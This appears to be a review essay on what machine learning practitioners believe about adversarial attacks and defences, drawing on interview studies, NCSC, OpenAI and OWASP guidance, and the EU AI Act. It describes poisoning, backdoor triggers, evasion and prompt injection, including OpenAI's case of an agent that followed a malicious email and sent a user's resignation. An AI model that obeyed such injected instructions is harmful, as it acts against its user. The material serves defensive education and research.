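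A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works and where it can fail. To study mental models, Bieringer and colleagues asked participants to describe a current project, draw its pipeline (the steps from collecting data to using the finished model), and then mark where security problems might arise.

Next, the interviewers gave participants short descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Participants used a different colour to add the attacks they considered relevant. Two researchers separately labelled the themes in each interview and drawing, then compared their labels.

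Participants often started by discussing an attack on a model and ended up discussing ordinary computer security. The next table compares what some of them thought an attacker would need with what could be enough.

| Attack | What a participant thought the attacker would need | What could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Details of how the company runs the model, including its access keys | A way to send the model an altered input |
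| Membership inference | A login to the company's computers | A way to send inputs and see the model's answers |
| Planting a hidden trigger | A malicious software library in the company's code | A way to add examples to the training data |
| Poisoning | A way through Google's cloud security | Permission to upload data that the model later learns from |

Confusing adversarial attacks with ordinary security breaches can lead people to rely on the wrong protection. A strong password keeps an intruder out of a company's computers, but it doesn't stop a customer from uploading an altered photograph through the normal form. Ordinary security still helps protect the model from theft, which matters because an attacker with a stolen copy can use it to prepare stronger attacks.

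The participants distinguished between ordinary security threats and attacks on models. Eleven mentioned data breaches and three mentioned membership inference, but only two mentioned both, even though either can expose private data. Participants tended to accept that ordinary threats, such as stolen passwords, were real, but questioned whether attacks on models happened.

Formal education did not reliably prevent mistakes. One participant who reported high knowledge of adversarial machine learning thought of poisoning as a problem for neural networks, although it affects other kinds of model too. Another reported no training in security but correctly explained that someone could send the company 100,000 images, collect the answers and use them to build a copy of its model.

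The larger survey found similar confusion. One participant dismissed evasion because the company had login checks, access controls, monitoring and encryption. In five answers about evasion, participants referred to training data, which an evasion attack doesn't change.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports similar answers from a survey of 12 professionals in security or machine learning, recruited at a 2023 conference and through a university's alumni network. Two thought companies could avoid attacks by following basic security practices, and another recommended encrypting data to prevent tampering. Encryption can stop an outsider from changing stored training data, but it can't help if harmful examples enter through a legitimate source.

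### Seeing the whole system

Researchers usually study an attack on one model, but the participants Bieringer and colleagues interviewed more often thought about a whole workflow. Eleven of the 15 described their project as a sequence of steps, six mentioned several uses of machine learning or several pipelines, and five described how the machine learning fitted into a larger product.

Considering the whole system can be more realistic than considering one model. Suppose one model finds a face in a photograph and a second identifies the person. To make the system identify the wrong person, an attacker has to alter the photograph so that the first model still finds the face and the second gets it wrong. An attack that works on the second model alone may fail on the system. But the system also gives the attacker more places to interfere, such as the source of the photographs or the people who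 label them.

Thinking about the whole system also made it harder for some participants to say exactly what could go wrong. One participant, when asked to describe a specific threat, mentioned "internal threats, external threats" and interference with communications. Another said that the protective measures were all in the interface that other programs used to access the model, but had to check the documentation to explain what they were.

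### Why many expect no attack

Seven of the 15 participants doubted that real attackers would have the motive or ability to attack their models. One, who worked on medical software, could not see what anyone would gain from fooling the model. Four said the risk was the responsibility of someone else, such as a client or another team.

It can be reasonable to doubt that anyone has a motive to attack a system, because a threat model should describe attackers who might plausibly exist. Other reasons for not worrying were weaker. One company let people upload images to a community feature, and its representative was not worried about poisoning because the company had seen few attempts to abuse the feature. But an upload that deceives the system may look like any other, so a company can miss attacks it isn't looking for.

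Grosse and colleagues asked participants in the larger survey why they considered an attack irrelevant. The table shows how many times each reason came up. A dash means the reason was not among the five most common for that attack.

| Reason | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker can't reach the data or the model | 14 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| The attack doesn't apply to this use | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
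| An attacker would lack the motive or ability | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| People check the data | 5 | – | – | – |
| Some other defence is in place | 5 | 4 | – | – |

Many of these answers could be correct. Outsiders have little opportunity to poison training data that a company collects entirely in its own clinical studies. Membership inference matters less when the training data is already public. But the operators of a public service can't assume that attackers have no access to its inputs, since anyone who can send an ordinary input can also send an altered one.

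It is also hard to tell whether some of these answers describe a defence. *Why do so?* (2022), a short workshop paper on the same survey, labels the answers about unreachable data "data access control defense", while the longer paper labels them "no data access". The difference matters because access controls need maintenance and can fail, whereas a system that takes no data from outsiders may not need them for this purpose.

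### Protection that people adopted for other reasons

Thirteen of the 15 participants in the interview study mentioned ordinary security measures such as passwords or encryption, and the other two mentioned no protection. Eight of the 13 also described techniques that could make a model harder to attack, but they had often adopted these for other purposes.

For example, one company looked for inputs on which its model had low confidence and used them to train the next version. It did this to make the model more accurate, but such retraining can also hinder an attacker.

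Suppose a seller discovers that a coloured border on a photograph makes a marketplace's model uncertain whether the picture shows a banned product. If the marketplace labels such pictures correctly and trains the model on them, the next version may recognise the product despite the border. The seller would have to find a new trick, even though nobody at the marketplace was thinking about attacks.

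Retraining a model on inputs it is unsure about only protects against attacks that make it unsure. An altered picture that the model gets wrong with high confidence won't be sent back for retraining. Retraining can also let attackers poison the training data if the new examples come from users and nobody checks their labels.

Human review can also hinder an attack unintentionally. A company may ask staff to check users' corrections because many corrections are careless, and the staff will also remove some false labels that an attacker submitted. Three participants kept people involved in their systems for reasons unrelated to attacks. Two others understood that human involvement also made attacks harder, and one of them said that their company did not blindly trust user feedback and would have to check the data by hand.

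Reviewers may accept an image whose changes are too small to see. They may also miss poisoning attacks that use normal-looking examples with correct labels.

Three participants used models whose decisions people could interpret, but only one did so for security. If a model approves a suspicious document because of a meaningless mark in the corner, an explanation of its decision may reveal the trick, but only if someone reads the explanation and recognises that the mark shouldn't matter.

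A company that doesn't know a process protects it may remove that process without considering security. For example, it might stop reviewing user corrections once most of them are accurate, which would make poisoning easier. Bieringer and colleagues did not investigate whether this had happened at any of the companies.

### Do they believe that defences work?

Of these studies, the one by Bieringer and colleagues comes closest to an answer. Nine of its 15 participants believed they had techniques in place that worked as defences. The researchers did not test these techniques. They counted anything that made an attack harder as a defence, so a participant could be right about having one even if a determined attacker could get past it.

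Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts wrongly expected the algorithms in popular machine learning software, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, to be secure against attack already. The researchers suggest that the analysts were used to conventional software, which they assumed large companies such as Google and Facebook had tested thoroughly. But a model can be easy to fool even when the software used to train it has no faults.

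Some organisations also passed responsibility to their suppliers. Ten of the 28 used machine learning services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. One respondent who used such a service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

Others had more realistic expectations. One engineer did not expect any system to be immune to deception, but wanted to know how well a system would perform, how it might fail and what the worst outcome could be. Published robust accuracy figures cover only part of this, because researchers usually measure them on standard images with fixed limits on the attack, not on the engineer's own system.

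Boenisch and colleagues asked participants whether they knew of and had used various protective methods. Grosse and colleagues counted the measures in place at each participant's organisation, including documentation and incident response plans. These results don't show whether participants thought the measures worked, since a participant could report several while believing that none would stop a capable attacker.

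Kakkad and colleagues asked participants for ways to improve security, but did not report how well participants thought existing defences worked. In their review of earlier research, they describe several approaches as "proven effective", including adversarial training, detection and feature squeezing. Researchers defeated feature squeezing in 2017.

None of these studies measured overconfidence. Researchers could measure it by showing practitioners a particular defence and threat model, asking how often an attack would succeed, and comparing the answers with the results of an adaptive attack.

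### How far do the findings apply?

The interview studies are better evidence of what practitioners may believe than of how common each belief is. Nine of 15 is 60%, but even in a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 84%. The 15 were not a random sample, and seven of them came from three companies. Two large multinational companies refused to take part after internal risk assessments, so the interviews provide little evidence about big organisations.

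The larger surveys have a different weakness, because people chose whether to respond. Of the 1,471 people who opened the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, only 94 finished it. The researchers suspect that people already interested in security were more likely to take part, in which case awareness among other practitioners may be even lower. Nine people declined to fill in the questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues because they felt they knew too little or thought the subject did not concern them, which would bias the results in the same direction.

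The studies' similar results are encouraging, but they are not independent confirmation. Bieringer and Grosse worked on both of the 2022 studies and chose which attacks to ask about partly based on the ranking by Kumar and colleagues.

The four main studies are also dated. They came out before language model agents were in wide use, and none of them included prompt injection in its list of attacks. More recent papers still rely on them. For example, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) bases its claim that practitioners' awareness is low partly on the survey that Boenisch and colleagues ran in 2020.

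A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study of what developers of language model applications believe about defences. The older findings may not apply to them. For example, someone who answers a question about evasion by talking about access keys has probably misunderstood the attack, but access controls may be a reasonable answer to a question about prompt injection, because an agent that can't open a private file can't send it to an attacker.

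## Where do practitioners learn about the problem?

Practitioners who know about adversarial machine learning often came across it by chance. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about what they had learned and where, and what they had done to protect their models. Nearly half did not know of the subject, and only one had put a defence in place. Since then, public bodies and AI companies have started to say openly that prompt injection has no complete defence, although the warning is easier to find in some of their publications than in others.

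### Interviews that did not advertise security

Earlier surveys probably attracted people who already cared about security. Mink and colleagues tried to avoid this by advertising paid interviews on Upwork, a freelancing website, without mentioning security or privacy. The interviewers first asked about each participant's education and current project, to see whether anyone raised security unprompted. They then asked what participants knew about adversarial machine learning.

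They also asked people who claimed to know the subject to explain it. Some were thinking of generative adversarial networks, a way of training image generators that has a similar name but is unrelated to defending a model.

The participants had 1 to 14 years of experience, lived on five continents and worked on projects ranging from property prices to military intelligence. They were all aged between 23 and 37. Freelancers on Upwork may also have less contact with security specialists than permanent staff at a large company. The researchers wanted to find out what stops people from defending their models, and deliberately did not measure how common each obstacle was. For most findings, they report only that "several" or "a few" participants mentioned something.

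### Learning what a job or a degree requires

No one can keep up with everything published on machine learning, so participants mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, and that rarely included attacks on models.

Only one participant remembered a project where the assigned work included defending against such attacks. This participant, who worked in military intelligence, saw attacks "all the time". Even there, clients often did not ask for protection, and the team had to convince the companies that supplied its data that the attacks were real. In other projects, clients or managers decided what the model had to do, and participants doubted that these people knew or cared about attacks on models. Practitioners who learn only what their projects require may not hear about the problem until a client hears about it.

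Compliance training reached more people, and for several participants it was the only security teaching they had ever had. It covered passwords, fake emails and access to code and data. This may help explain why practitioners in other studies described login checks when asked about evasion.

A few participants took longer security courses, usually because a client or a government agency required a certificate. One had earned certificates to convince large clients that the company took data privacy seriously. None of the courses covered attacks on models. In 2023 Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in the subject, so clients could not have required one.

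Three participants had studied the subject in master's programmes. Two had taken courses based mainly on reading research papers, and the third remembered two or three lectures on data privacy. All three could name at least one threat to real systems, but none could concretely describe a way to protect the data or the model.

Three people are too few to show how universities teach the subject, and they may have forgotten parts of their courses. But the gap they shared matters, because someone who remembers the attack but not the defence has little basis for judging a product sold as a defence, and may not know that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

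Teaching the subject only in master's programmes also leaves out many practitioners. Mink and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 38% of practitioners had only an undergraduate degree. Others come from unrelated subjects and learn machine learning through platforms such as Coursera and Udemy. No participant had encountered attacks on models in an online course.

### Papers, podcasts and colleagues

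Research papers contain most of what is known about attacks and defences, but participants found them hard to use. The participant in military intelligence guessed that one practitioner in ten could read them. Another, who had to read each paper three or four times, said they require too much background knowledge. Some wanted to know what a technique would do in a real product, and others had struggled to reproduce published results.

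That last complaint is justified, since Carlini and colleagues could not run most of the published defences they collected. Papers can also mislead newcomers. A paper that proposes a defence usually reports high robust accuracy, and the evidence that the defence fails may appear a year later in a different paper. A reader who finds only the first paper will wrongly believe that the defence works.

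Podcasts, blogs and social media reached people who would never have looked for the subject, and several participants had heard of it nowhere else. One had learned from a podcast about tricks for fooling image detectors, but had not connected them with their own work. These sources concentrated on attacks, and a participant who worked in banking remembered more about the hacker's side of the story than about the model.

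Participants often started with a blog post and then read further, but none had done this for attacks on models. Mink and colleagues suggest that the subject may have seemed irrelevant to participants' jobs, or that the posts did not direct them to anything they could use.

Colleagues strongly influenced what participants learned by recommending courses and papers and explaining the difficult parts. Only the participant in military intelligence had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security. Companies also held conferences, programming competitions and lunchtime talks, but no participant remembered attacks on models coming up at any of them.

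### From hearing about attacks to preventing them

Only one participant had tested a model against adversarial attacks before releasing it, and nobody monitored a running model for them. Several tested how their models handled unusual inputs. One offered colleagues a treat if they could break the model, and others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. Such tests are good at finding ordinary mistakes but not worst-case ones.

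Another participant's team sometimes compared its current data with data from a month earlier. The comparison could reveal large-scale poisoning but would probably miss a single altered image.

Better teaching would remove only some of the obstacles. Participants described short deadlines and tight budgets, and one estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year in total. A participant who built financial models said a bank would not accept any loss of accuracy. Another thought customers would accept some loss if an attack could destroy the whole project. Responsibility was also often unclear, with participants assigning it to the security team, the web developers or the company's owner.

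Many participants said they would look for a ready-made tool if they had to protect a model. One would search for a Python package, and another would see what Google's cloud service offered. Several such tools existed, but no participant knew of any.

### What libraries and leaderboards imply

Mink and colleagues recommend including defences in popular machine learning libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. This would make the defences much easier to find. One participant thought a mention in TensorFlow would spread the word quickly.

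A library's list of defences can also mislead people. A programmer can usually trust a library's encryption function, and might reasonably expect to trust a function labelled as a defence too. Suppose a library offered both thermometer encoding and adversarial training. A developer might choose thermometer encoding because it avoids the computation needed to generate attacks during training, without knowing that Athalye and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to zero. To prevent this mistake, the library's documentation would have to describe each defence's threat model, the computation it requires and any later attacks that broke it.

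Other tools help developers find weaknesses by attacking their own systems. Vassilev and colleagues mention two free ones for language models, Garak and PyRIT. A developer who sees an attack succeed knows the system is vulnerable to it, but learns much less if every attack fails, because attacks the tool didn't try might still work.

Leaderboards show failure more clearly. On RobustBench, even the top networks make many mistakes under attack. But a ranking by robust accuracy also suggests that the top network is the best one to use, when the best choice depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do.

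The two versions of ResNet-50 on RobustBench illustrate the problem. The ordinary one is right on 76.52% of unaltered images and no attacked ones, and the adversarially trained one on 64.02% and 34.96%. If *a* is the share of images that an attacker has altered, the two versions give equally many correct answers overall when:

> 76.52 × (1 − a) = 64.02 × (1 − a) + 34.96 × a

Solving for *a* gives about 0.26, so the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes unless attackers alter more than about 26% of the images. If they alter 1%, the robust network is the better choice only when a mistake on an attacked image does at least 35 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one. That could easily be true of a system that checks identity documents, but not of one that sorts holiday photographs.

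Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences on several properties. A new defence is clearly better if it improves one property without making another worse. If it is more robust but less accurate, the choice depends on the application, so a single ranking cannot show which defence to use. A leaderboard for image classifiers does not cover poisoning or prompt injection, and its test images may be very unlike a company's own data.

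### Have courses improved?

There is some evidence that courses teach practitioners about the problem, at least for prompt injection. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security. In December 2025 he wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many, but not all, courses on building AI systems now cover prompt injection, and that specialised courses are also available.

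This is one expert's impression, given without figures, and it can't be compared directly with the 2023 interviews, which covered attacks on models more generally. A course can include a lesson on prompt injection without explaining that no complete defence exists. The expert also writes that even experienced web developers do not understand the problem well.

Practitioners can now also learn from practical exercises, such as Gray Swan's public competitions and the self-study course that supplied some of the defences in *AutoAdvExBench*. Breaking a defence is a memorable way to learn that defences can fail. However, people have to seek out these exercises, so they may not reach those who believe machine learning and security are separate subjects.

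Mink and colleagues want universities to teach attacks in compulsory undergraduate courses and to give defences more attention. They recommend showing students that defences can prevent attacks or help people detect and limit them. Students could, however, learn a list of techniques and become more confident than the evidence justifies. Mink and colleagues avoid recommending particular defences, partly because nobody knows whether today's will keep working. A course could reduce overconfidence by having students read the paper that proposed a defence alongside the later one that broke it.

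### What public bodies and developers now admit

Practitioners can also learn about the problem from official guidance, company announcements and the law. Vassilev and colleagues published the current NIST taxonomy in March 2025, and David C's post followed on 8 December. Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about a web browser with a built-in agent.

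OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of software security risks, has published two lists that deal with language models. It announced one for agents in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025) and published an updated list for language model applications in August 2026. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets security requirements for high-risk AI systems.

| Source | On whether a complete defence exists | Main advice or requirement |
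|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Resisting evasion while staying accurate "remains an open problem", and current measures do not fully protect against prompt injection | Design the system on the assumption that prompt injection can happen |
| David C | Prompt injection may never be fully preventable | Limit the possible damage, and avoid language models where the remaining risk is too high |
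| OpenAI | Prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved | Limit the agent's access, check its requests for confirmation and give it specific instructions |
| OWASP | Leaders of the 2026 project advise against relying on a model that nobody can fool | Contain the damage and give agents little autonomy |
| Article 15 | Makes no statement | Take appropriate measures against attacks |

David C's explanation is the clearest. He wrote it because many security professionals he had talked to assumed that prompt injection was like SQL injection, an attack on databases that they already knew how to prevent. A carelessly written website might insert whatever a visitor types into a database command, which lets a visitor type part of a command and have the database run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the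 text as a command.

A language model does not separate instructions from data, and neither marking text as data nor training the model to ignore instructions in that text creates a firm boundary. David C therefore advises developers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a program with special permissions that an outsider can trick into misusing them.

He recommends a simple design rule from an online discussion. When a model reads text from someone, it should have only the permissions that person would have. A model that reads a job application could then summarise it, but could not approve the applicant for an interview. He also suggests recording failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

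He warns readers to distrust any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection. This advice is especially useful to people looking for a ready-made defence. He links to the study in which Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve defences but does not describe its results, so readers have to follow the link to learn how badly those defences failed.

Vassilev and colleagues cover far more kinds of attack, in a much longer document. They mention in the executive summary that common defences have limitations, but they don't say that evasion is an open problem until the end of the section on defences against it. Earlier in that section, they list three approaches that "have proven to be resilient": adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. A reader who stopped there could easily conclude that the problem was solved.

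Stronger warnings appear later. Detecting adversarial examples is in theory as hard as classifying them correctly. One result for language models is that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues still consider testing worthwhile, because it can make attacks too difficult for some attackers.

They also describe real cases that might persuade practitioners who doubt anyone would attack a model. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its system with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In another case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a fake-website detector had been uncertain about. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring, which students might not expect after a course devoted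 to gradients.

OpenAI's post is mainly about progress. The company trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacking model can try an injection in a simulation, examine the agent's reasoning, and improve the injection before using it. In one example, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks like this and released the new version to all Atlas users.

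Near the end of the post, OpenAI says that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. The statement is credible partly because OpenAI has a commercial reason not to make it. But the post gives no success rates for attacks before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much risk remains. OpenAI also hopes that people will one day trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague.

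For now, it recommends that users help protect themselves by keeping the agent logged out of websites when possible and avoiding broad requests, such as handling all of their email. Users can also prevent harm by checking each purchase or message before approving it, but only if they notice what is wrong.

News coverage made both warnings more prominent. Nolan (2025) put OpenAI's admission in the headline of her Fortune article, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* said that "many users" confuse prompt injection with SQL injection, although David C had been writing about security professionals. Readers of the Computer Weekly article might therefore assume that their own security team already understands the problem.

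### How OWASP ranks the risks

OWASP's lists probably influence developers' work more directly, because they are meant as practical checklists. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked prompt injection first in 2026 for the third straight year. SC Media reports that the next two risks were disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more power to act than it should have.

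TechFeed reports that the ranking gives about 75% of the weight to a vote by practitioners and 25% to incident data. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Under this weighting, a risk that scored 10 out of 10 with voters but only 2 for incidents, because it had few, would total 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. A risk that scored 7 with voters and 10 for incidents would total 7.75, so it would rank lower despite causing far more recorded harm.

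The voters may still be right. Companies may miss successful attacks or keep them secret, and few attackers will have targeted a type of system that has only just appeared. But the ranking largely reflects what practitioners already believe, and other practitioners then learn from it. A developer who reads only the final order would miss the disagreements between the vote and the data, which OWASP found more instructive than the agreements, as quoted by the security company Invicti (2026).

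The advice with the 2026 list is more useful than the ranking for someone who believes a defence will stop every attack. TechFeed reports that the project's leaders, Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros, tell developers to build systems that limit the damage when an attacker fools the model. The list for agents likewise recommends "least agency", or giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, limited task. Aikido, another security company, explains in its summary that agents often cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

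TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes other recommended measures, including strict input checks, limited permissions and human oversight. These differ in strength, which a reader could miss. Limited permissions still work after an attacker has fooled the model, whereas input checks work only if they detect the attack, and an attacker can reword a malicious instruction in endless ways.

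### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples.

The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and specifies no threat model. It refers to detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them, which implies that prevention does not always work. A reader might still conclude from the word "prevent" that complete protection is available.

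These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Participants in the study by Mink and colleagues often took security courses because a client or an agency required them to, so the postponement may delay one of the stronger reasons for companies to teach their staff about attacks on models.

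## What do interview studies tell participants about unsolved problems?

Some practitioners first learn from a research interview that models can be attacked. One data scientist told Mink and colleagues that they knew about security problems with data but had never heard of any with models. The interviewer's reply may affect whether that person goes back to work trusting a defence that fails. Bieringer and Grosse's team told participants that adversarial robustness was unsolved, but only when the team thought it necessary. Other interviewers defined the subject or listed some risks. None of these studies reported what participants understood about defences afterwards.

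### Why interviewers wait

Interviewers who want to know what participants believe can't begin by correcting them, because the correction may change their answers, an effect called priming. If a researcher says that no known defence stops every adversarial example and then asks how well the company's model is protected, a participant who would have said "fully" may say "partly", and the researcher will record their own view as the participant's.

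Giving participants a definition can also change their answers. They may recognise the description and feel that they knew about the attack all along. But if they aren't given a definition, they may not recognise an attack they know by another name, or may claim to know a subject they have confused with something else.

A definition can also create a misunderstanding. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021), an early version of their paper on 15 practitioners, gives an example from one interview. The researchers' written description of poisoning mentioned that an attacker might install a "backdoor", meaning a hidden trigger in the model. One participant replied that this could only happen through malicious Python modules, because in ordinary computer security a backdoor is a hidden way into a program. The researchers blamed the ambiguous term,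 so the mistake is weak evidence of what the participant believed before the interview.

Researchers can reduce the conflict with a debriefing. They collect the answers first, then explain what the study was about and correct any misunderstandings. This matters especially when the interviewer is an expert, because a participant who describes a safeguard and hears no objection may take the silence as approval.

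An interviewer who debriefs participants usually hasn't tested their systems, and so can say that a safeguard is unproven but not whether it would fail. Participants may also talk about the debriefing with colleagues who haven't been interviewed yet. Some of the people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed had passed the invitation on to co-workers. In a study like this, researchers could send the full explanation to everyone after the last interview.

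### A warning given "if required"

Bieringer and colleagues described specific attacks only late in the interview, after participants had marked threats on their drawings and listed their countermeasures. Participants added the described attacks in a second colour, so the researchers could separate people's own ideas from those the descriptions had suggested. Five of the 15 had not mentioned attacks on models until the interviewers asked.

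Participants still had some warning of the subject. They had already reported in a questionnaire whether they had studied adversarial machine learning, and the interviewer began by mentioning the security of machine learning. Someone who hadn't thought about attacks for months might therefore have had them in mind from the start of the interview.

After the interview, participants rated how familiar they had been with various attacks before the study. Asking earlier could have primed them, but by this point they had just read about some of the attacks and had to remember what they knew 40 minutes before. The researchers included two obscure attacks to catch people who claimed to know everything, and most participants said they didn't know these. This suggests that most participants didn't answer carelessly, but hindsight may still have affected their ratings of the attacks they had just read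 about.

The only account of what participants heard about the state of the field is in a footnote, where the researchers write that they knew adversarial machine learning was "far from being solved" and told participants so "if required". In the same footnote, they define a defence broadly as anything that makes an attack harder, including retraining.

"If required" could mean that a participant asked, that they said something wrong, or that the interviewer thought the participant's system was at risk. The paper doesn't report how many people received the warning, what words the interviewers used or how anyone responded. The written descriptions of the attacks explained the attacker's goals and gave examples, but did not mention defences.

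After the interviews, many participants asked about defences against particular attacks, and some said the interview had made them more aware of the subject. These conversations were off the record, so if the interviewers explained then that adversarial robustness was an unsolved problem, the transcripts would not include it.

The broad definition of a defence makes it even harder to guess which participants received the warning. Suppose one of the nine who believed they had working defences said, "We retrain the model on doubtful images, so we're protected." An interviewer using that definition might see nothing to correct, even if the participant believed that retraining would stop every attack.

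The definition suited a study of what companies do, but a count based on it can't distinguish people who think they have slowed an attacker from people who think they are safe.

Some participants may have needed no warning. One who worked in cybersecurity said there was "no perfect security" and defence depended on monitoring and vigilance. Six others became uneasy and unsure about attacks on models when the interviewers raised the subject, including three who had not mentioned it before and two who had given it low priority. Their unease shows that the interview affected them, but not whether they learned which defences to distrust.

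### When a definition is not enough

Mink and colleagues defined adversarial machine learning for participants only after asking what they knew about it. The interviewers adapted their definition from Bieringer and colleagues and added several examples of attacks. This order kept the definition from influencing the earlier answers and gave everyone a common basis for the remaining questions.

During the explanation, several participants misunderstood what an attacker needs or which defences work, and similar mistakes had come up elsewhere in the interviews. One participant's company let customers send inputs to its models over the internet, but the participant thought an adversarial example would require access to the company's internal systems. Another, who worked in banking, expected the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models. But a client who is allowed to use a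 model can extract private data through ordinary requests, which the security team may have no reason to block.

Mink and colleagues report that only a detailed discussion resolved the misunderstandings. This suggests that a few sentences at the end of a survey would not be enough, because a person can accept the definition and still imagine the wrong attacker. However, the researchers don't say how many people were confused, and they themselves judged whether a misunderstanding was resolved. Some participants may have agreed out of politeness, or because the interview had already lasted more than an hour.

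Correcting one mistake can also allow another. The paper explains that ordinary security measures may not stop attacks on models, and gives randomized smoothing as an example of a defence against evasion. A participant who heard only this might conclude that randomized smoothing would make their model safe, but its guarantees cover only small changes. A good explanation would need to include the limits of randomized smoothing as well as those of the password.

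Some of the participants who said they would look for a Python package to protect a model had learned about the threat from the explanation minutes earlier. Their answers are useful evidence of how newly informed people would look for help, but not of what they had planned before the interview.

One engineer said the subject was important and that they might look for courses on how people misuse models. Another still considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields" and did not want to pursue the subject. Mink and colleagues suggest that simply explaining the connection may encourage people to learn more. The first engineer's response supports this, but the researchers did not report whether anyone later took a course.

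### Presenting risks to security staff

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied people who know much more about computer attacks. Between January 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 25 staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intrusions. The participants worked for 17 organisations, mostly in Europe, and included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models, but they were not necessarily experts in machine learning.

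The interviewers first asked each participant to suggest uses for language models, draw an ideal workflow that included one, and then argue against their own design. The interviewers then presented five risks, each with a one-sentence definition, because participants might not have thought of them. Participants rated the likelihood and possible harm of each risk and suggested ways to reduce it.

| Risk | Definition, in brief | Response |
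|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model may invent information that misleads security decisions | A majority considered the possible harm critical |
| Bias | Systematic biases may lead to unfair decisions and priorities | Ratings differed sharply, and many dismissed the risk |
| Model drift | The model may get worse or fall behind as threats change | Participants generally considered it manageable |
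| Over-reliance | Excessive dependence may reduce necessary human oversight | It received the highest rating in almost all interviews |
| Data leakage | The model may expose sensitive information | Participants feared serious harm, but almost all thought it easy to prevent |

Most participants said the structured reflection had helped them identify risks they had not considered before. The list may have helped, and so may the exercise of criticising their own designs. Thurner and colleagues did not measure understanding before and after the presentation. They acknowledge that going through the list may have made its risks seem more important, but they accepted this so that enthusiasm for language models would not hide well-known problems.

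The wording may have influenced the ratings too. Dependence is hard to call harmless when it is defined as "excessive" and as reducing "necessary" oversight. The definition of bias mentioned unfairness, which may not have made participants think of missed attacks. They took bias more seriously when they expected it to cause missed attacks, so they might have rated it higher if the definition had mentioned overlooking rare kinds of intrusion. Researchers could check this by giving each wording to a random half of the participants, but 25 people would be enough to detect only a very large difference.

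The list left out prompt injection and data poisoning because the researchers had chosen to present consequences of using language models, not ways to attack them. Many participants raised such attacks anyway. One analyst warned that prompt injection could take over a language model completely and stressed that no reliable defence existed, a fact that an interviewer might have felt obliged to disclose. However, the participants were security professionals who had volunteered for a study of language models, so the typical developer may know less.

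Hearing about a risk did not tell participants whether their remedies would work. Nearly all suggested reducing invented answers with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model, but only one reported using it. Attackers can plant documents in such systems. The interviewers ended by inviting participants to name further risks and share final thoughts. The paper does not describe the interviewers discussing how well the suggested remedies worked.

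### What a test of lasting understanding would need

None of the three studies reports testing what participants still understood weeks later. Such a test would need questions with known answers. Researchers could describe a filter that stopped every prompt injection in a standard test, then ask how often an attacker who adapts to the filter would succeed. Nasr and colleagues measured one such answer, a 71% success rate against PIGuard protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro.

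A participant who answers 0% trusts the filter far too much, while one who answers 100% trusts it too little and might remove a filter that stops common attacks. The explanation would be meant to bring estimates closer to the measured result. If someone's estimate rose from 5% before the explanation to 65% just after it, then fell to 30% six weeks later, the explanation worked but much of its effect wore off. The later questions should describe a different defence, so that people can't repeat a number they remember.

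The researchers would also need a comparison group that received the explanation only after the study ended. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether people had learned from the interview or from the news. Taking the initial test might prompt people to read about the subject, so another group could skip it.

Suppose 60% of people who receive no explanation still trust a broken defence at the end, compared with 40% of those who receive one. The study would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a quarter of participants ignored the final questionnaire, researchers would have to recruit about 130 per group, or 260 in total. The three interview studies had between 15 and 25 participants each, so a survey or an online course would be a more practical setting.

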